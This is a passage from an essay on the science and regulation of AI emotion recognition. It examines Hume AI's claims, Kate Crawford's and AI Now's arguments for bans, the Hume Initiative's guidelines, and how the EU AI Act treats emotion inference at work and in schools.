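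The second wording goes further than the company's tests can support. Hume AI checked the model's confidence against human listeners on 6,849 of its own questions. When the model was 75% confident in an answer, the listeners' top answer matched it 74% of the time. This is a good reason to trust the model's confidence about what listeners would say, but it isn't comparable evidence that a caller has a 75% chance of being frustrated. Yet developers can link a confidence threshold to a business rule such as "if frustrated, escalate", which treats what listeners would say as what the caller feels.

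The older service had this problem too. In its FAQ, Hume AI clearly warns that the scores are "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing", but also suggests custom models for "assessing the level of stress or joy from vocal or facial cues" and for tracking anxiety across therapy sessions. A therapist wants to know whether the patient is anxious rather than whether ten strangers would say so. The suggested chatbot prompt, "The user sounds calm but a little frustrated", also omits the scores, so the chatbot can't distinguish a strong signal from a faint one.

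Hume AI's *The Science of What a Voice Reveals*, posted after Cowen's departure, contains both positions. Plushcap's *Hume Blog*, an index of the company's posts, dates it to May 2026 and credits it to Ettinger, the new chief executive. Ettinger writes that emotional meaning is "defined by what human listeners perceive", and also that trained listeners can predict "a remarkable amount about a speaker's state" from tone of voice alone. The second claim may be true, but agreement among listeners cannot establish it, because it is about speakers. Ettinger gives no figures for it.

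Affectiva had the same gap. It advertised that it could tell clients "how your customers and viewers feel", but when Gratch looked into its documentation, he found that the algorithm copied what observers who didn't know the context would say a face was showing. Hume AI describes its own models in much the same way, but puts the warning where developers are more likely to see it.

### Reverse inference, and the case for it

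Andrew McStay, who chairs a working group on technical standards for AI that imitates empathy, and Vian Bakir think Hume AI still uses reverse inference to judge what people feel, though "with greater precision and credibility". They wrote this in a guest post about Hume AI's collaboration with the AI company Anthropic, while Cowen was Hume AI's chief executive. They also credit him with acknowledging the limits of older emotion recognition.

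Cowen could fairly reply that the model makes no such inference. It predicts ratings, which exist whether or not anyone was angry. But McStay and Bakir are right about most of the uses the company proposes. A voice assistant that apologises because a caller scores high on frustration is acting as though the caller is frustrated. Even Brooks, in the post that rules out mind-reading, wants AI to understand how we say things and "what that indicates about our preferences", which are not visible on a face either. Under this distinction, the developer or the chatbot that receives the scores makes the inference instead of the model.

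The best defence of acting on such signals is that people do it all the time. A receptionist who hears an edge in someone's voice asks whether everything is all right. The receptionist may be wrong, but it would be odd to insist on proof before asking, and a voice assistant that ignored sighs would be worse to deal with. Gratch doesn't make this comparison, but he similarly concludes that such signals can inform decisions if people measure and interpret them with care.

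That care includes knowing the situation. In a competitive-game study that Gratch worked on, context predicted people's guesses about another player's emotions better than the player's expressions did. The receptionist knows the visitor has been waiting for an hour. A model trained on isolated clips doesn't have that information, although developers can add some context to a request to the Audio Decision API.

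The receptionist also quickly learns of a mistake, because the visitor says, "No, I'm fine, I've just got a cold." An assistant that asks before it acts can get the same correction. But Hume AI also advertises its Audio Decision API for searching recordings, where the speakers aren't there to correct mistakes. It says the API is fast enough to make 40,000 recordings searchable in minutes, for example to find every call where the customer sounded frustrated.

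## The case for bans and how Cowen's position answers it

Kate Crawford and the AI Now Institute object most strongly to uses of emotion recognition in which people with a lot to lose have little say over how a company scores them. For example, a job applicant whose recorded interview gets a low score for enthusiasm may never learn of the score or get a chance to explain that they had a cold.

### How Ekman's theory got into the software

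Crawford made her case in the "Affect" chapter of her 2021 book *Atlas of AI*. She adapted it for *The Atlantic* as *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion* (2021), where she asks why so many engineers accepted Ekman's theory of universal emotions while scientists still disputed it.

Part of her answer is that in the mid-1960s the American defence research agency DARPA gave Ekman a large grant, which let him begin his studies of universality. He showed photographs of posed faces to people in Chile, Argentina, Brazil, the United States and Japan, and asked them to pick an emotion for each face from a list. The historian of science Ruth Leys, whom Crawford cites, thinks this was circular because Ekman assumed that the posed faces showed emotions free of cultural influence, then treated people's agreement about those faces as evidence that the emotions were universal.

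The rest of Crawford's answer is convenience. She writes that "the theory fit what the tools could do." Coding one minute of film by hand with Ekman's system took an hour, so researchers had a good reason to automate the work. A theory with six emotions and a face for each also gave programmers a simple way to sort photographs.

This history helps explain how a disputed theory became a routine assumption in engineering papers, many of which, according to Crawford, cite Ekman as though the matter were settled. It does not show that Ekman was wrong, because a defence agency can pay for good research and a convenient theory can be true.

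Crawford also compares emotion recognition with physiognomy, the old practice of judging people's character from their features. The Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater thought that bone structure revealed character, and others used skull measurements to support white supremacy. The comparison fits best when companies claim that their software detects personality, honesty or suitability for a job. It fits less well when software interprets an expression such as a scowl, because facial movements do carry some information about feelings, as the 2019 review found, while skull shape reveals nothing about character. Hume AI's models score expressions, so the comparison applies to them mainly when a customer uses the scores to judge someone's character.

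### What accuracy would not fix

Some of Crawford's objections would go away if the software worked. She cites research from the University of Maryland in which some facial recognition software rated Black faces as angrier and more contemptuous than white ones, even after allowing for how much people smiled. Better training data might correct that error.

The problem in her example of airport screening is harder to fix. An American programme called SPOT, which drew on Ekman's techniques, checked air travellers for 94 supposed signs of stress, fear or deception. Innocent passengers who have had bad experiences with police or border guards may really be frightened at a checkpoint, and a perfect fear detector would pick them out more reliably than a checklist does.

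Hiring raises a similar problem. In 2014 HireVue, which sells interview software, began comparing applicants' tone of voice and tiny facial movements with those of a client's top performers. It dropped the facial analysis in 2021 after criticism but, by Crawford's account, kept analyzing vocal tone. Even if the measurements were exact, an employer could reject an applicant with a flat voice because its current top performers happen to sound lively. The employer chose that standard, and the applicant has no way to challenge it.

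In *AI Emotion Recognition and Affective Injustice*, Dale and Gubka assume for the sake of argument that software can recognise emotions reliably. They object that it still cannot assess whether an emotion is apt, and that an emotion's aptness matters for how we ought to treat someone. For example, a camera might correctly detect that a student is bored but not that the lesson is terrible.

According to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, Ekman himself now argues that emotion recognition seriously threatens privacy and needs heavy regulation. So people can disagree with Crawford about much of the science and still agree with her that governments should intervene.

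### From regulation to a ban

In *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) called for strict regulation of affect recognition. They wrote that it often recalled "the pseudosciences of phrenology and physiognomy" and warned against linking it to hiring, insurance, education and policing. They wanted national laws with strong oversight and clear limits, a right for communities to reject the technology, and a high threshold for any consent.

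A year later, in the *AI Now 2019 Report*, Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) went further and asked regulators to ban affect recognition in important decisions that affect people's lives and opportunities. Their examples were choosing whom to interview or hire, pricing insurance, and assessing patients' pain or students' performance in school. They also wanted companies to stop deploying the technology until regulators acted.

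The proposed ban covers only important decisions about people. It would still allow a phone to take a photograph when everyone smiles, or a film studio to test a trailer on volunteers. AI Now also defined affect recognition as a type of facial recognition. Read literally, the ban would therefore not apply to an employer that scored only applicants' voices, although Crawford's criticism of HireVue suggests that she would want it to.

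AI Now's stated reason for the ban was that the science is contested, so companies can respond by trying to show that their own products work. They can respond similarly to Crawford's 2021 article in *Nature*, *Time to regulate AI that interprets human emotions*. She compares emotion recognition to the polygraph, which American authorities used for decades despite inconsistent results, and calls for legal protection from unproven uses in education, health care, employment and criminal justice. One of her examples is 4 Little Trees, a program from Hong Kong that labels children's emotions as they do classwork and forecasts their grades. Her argument about power is a better basis for a permanent ban, because a company cannot answer it by making its product more accurate.

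### Cowen's answer: rules for customers

Cowen does not appear to have replied publicly to Crawford or AI Now by name. His closest reply is in a podcast he recorded while still at Hume AI. According to TWiT's *The Ethics of AI That Reads Your Emotions*, an AI-generated summary that a person reviewed, he argued that blanket bans might backfire by preventing researchers from studying whether AI helps or harms its users. This does little to answer AI Now's proposed ban on using the technology to make decisions about people, because studying whether a chatbot makes people lonelier doesn't involve deciding who gets a job or what they pay for insurance. It is a better reply to the call for companies to stop deploying the technology altogether.

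Cowen's fuller answer is the Hume Initiative, the non-profit he set up alongside the company. In *Hume AI with Alan Cowen* (Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots, 2022), he said the public was "probably justifiably skeptical" about whether companies would use the technology for people or against them. He worried most about manipulation, for example that an app might detect that someone is in a bad mood because it is late and their food order has been cancelled, then show them something infuriating to keep them scrolling. He wanted algorithms to use such cues to improve how people feel over time.

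The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* set six conditions for "empathic" technology, which responds to cues of emotion. Its benefits should substantially outweigh its drawbacks, and it should serve people's emotional well-being instead of using their emotions for someone else's ends. It should also have scientific support, treat different groups fairly, be transparent and be used only with the informed consent of the people it affects.

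The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* divides uses into those the organisation supports under certain conditions and those it will never support. Cowen thought that broad principles alone leave it unclear who decides whether a use is acceptable. He mentioned guidance for health and wellness, digital assistants, photography and film, and gave mass surveillance as an example of an excluded use.

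The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* lists the 11 members of the ethics committee. They include Cowen and Keltner, along with a former research director at Affectiva, the founder of Google's Empathy Lab, and experts in privacy law and technical standards. Neither Crawford nor Barrett is on the list. The committee knew the field well but was not very independent of it. Cowen was also the Initiative's executive director, and in 2022 Hume AI was its only supporter.

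The six principles don't name any of the uses that AI Now wants to ban, so the middle column of this table is an interpretation:

| Use AI Now wants to ban | How the Initiative's principles seem to apply | What Cowen or Hume AI has suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Requires applicants' informed consent and a benefit to their well-being | Scoring candidate interviews to find moments for closer review |
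| Insurance prices | Hard to justify, because the scores would serve the insurer | No known suggestion |
| Pain assessment | Acceptable if patients consent and the benefits clearly outweigh the costs | Helping to triage patients and diagnose disorders, though not pain specifically |
| School performance | Acceptable if it serves students' well-being and they consent | Improving AI tutors with expressions that predict performance and well-being |

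Consent offers little protection in hiring, because an applicant who refuses may not get the job. The interview suggestion comes from Hume AI's current product page, which the company put up after Cowen left, but Plushcap lists a company post called "Voice AI for Recruiting" from April 2025, when he was still there. The product page leaves the final judgement to a person. But a recruiter with 300 recordings may listen only to the moments the software highlights, in which case the scores still affect who gets the job.

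The tutor suggestion, from Hume AI's FAQ for the older measurement service, is less worrying because the developer would use students' expressions to improve the tutor, not to grade the student. A tutor that slows down when a child sounds lost could be very useful. The main danger is that a school might want the same predictions of performance for its reports.

In the FAQ, the company also invites developers to test whether expression and language together predict mental health better than language alone. Claims to detect mental health fall under AI Now's definition of affect recognition. Still, a developer who checked the predictions against clinical diagnoses would have much better evidence than one whose app treats a frown as sadness. Whether the predictions help or harm the patient would depend a lot on who sees them, since a therapist and an insurer would use them very differently.

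### Does Hume AI hold customers to the guidelines?

Cowen said in 2022 that Hume AI's terms of use required customers to follow the Initiative's guidelines, and that anyone with an unsupported use could not use the platform. In its developer documentation, Hume AI applies the requirement to all commercial applications. In *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI*, a developer who tried the company's technology in 2024 recounts a product manager's promise that the company vetted all usage against its values.

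The link is harder to find now because Hume AI's *Terms of Service*, dated 5 October 2026, do not mention The Hume Initiative. The terms incorporate any other guidelines the company posts for the service, so the requirement in the documentation probably still binds customers, but anyone who reads only the terms would not know about it. Hume AI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, from July 2025, prohibits surveillance tools and unauthorised medical advice, among other things, but doesn't mention hiring, schools or insurance.

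The standard terms at least partly block one use on AI Now's list, assessing patients' pain. Customers may not submit patient information that US health privacy law protects, so an American hospital could not send in patients' recordings for this purpose. The company cites legal compliance as the reason, rather than doubt about the scores.

Other companies have written more specific rules. OpenAI's usage policy prohibits inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational settings, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. EU law has nearly the same rule.

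### What EU law bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Software that analyses only the words in a transcript falls outside the definition. Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

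In the Act's preamble, lawmakers justify the ban partly by these systems' limited reliability, specificity and generalisability, the criteria Barrett and colleagues used in 2019. They also cite the imbalance of power at work and in education, and the technology's intrusiveness. So the law draws on both halves of Crawford's argument, and a company cannot escape the ban by proving its product is accurate.

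The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban are not binding, but they show how regulators are likely to read it. The Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace, so using Hume AI's scores to infer applicants' emotions in interviews would probably be illegal in the EU. The Commission also reads the medical exception narrowly, so an employer could not rely on that exception to monitor staff for stress or burnout.

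The Commission also uses call centres as an example. A company may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but the ban does not stop it from tracking whether customers are angry. The same software on the same call could therefore be legal for the customer's voice and illegal for the agent's. Releasebot reproduces example questions for Hume AI's Audio Decision API, including "How patient does the agent sound?" An employer in the EU would need legal advice before asking that question, because it is unclear whether patience counts as an emotion.

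Most emotion recognition outside work and education is legal but counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed those duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Emotion recognition falls under the earlier date.

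The EU ban and AI Now's proposal only partly overlap. In schools and workplaces, the EU ban goes further because it prohibits inferring emotions whether or not a decision follows. A school could break the law by using an AI tutor that infers pupils' emotions, even if nobody uses the results to grade them. But the ban does not cover insurance pricing, and software that only assesses pain falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition because the Act treats pain as a physical state, not an emotion. The ban also generally does not cover police questioning of suspects. TIME reported in 2021 that a Brookings publication had suggested banning police use completely.

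### "Smile" and "amusement"

Under the Act's preamble, detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice, does not count as emotion recognition unless someone uses it to identify or infer an emotion. This exemption resembles Cowen's distinction between expressions and inner states.

Hume AI's outputs include both physical descriptions, such as "smile" for a face, and emotion words, such as "amusement". According to the company's science page, its current list for voices also includes both, with "amused" and "angry" alongside qualities like pace and energy. What follows is an interpretation of the Act's text, not a court's ruling.

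A "smile" score seems to qualify for the exemption if a camera uses it to decide when to take a picture. If a shop manager uses the same score, possibly from the same software, to check whether the staff are happy, the workplace ban applies instead.

An "amusement" score is harder to exempt, because the preamble lists amusement as an emotion. Hume AI could use Cowen's argument that the score only predicts observers' judgements. This might work for a researcher who studies how audiences perceive actors, but it would probably fail for an employer who monitors employees' amusement or frustration, since the employer wants the scores to learn about the employees. The exemption also covers only "readily apparent" expressions, and combining dozens of emotion scores goes far beyond noticing a smile.

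Microsoft took a more cautious approach before the Act existed. In June 2022 it announced that it would withdraw features of its face service designed to infer emotional states. It cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups, and privacy concerns. New customers lost access immediately, and existing ones had until June 2023. Microsoft also withdrew the service's smile detector and its estimates of age and gender.
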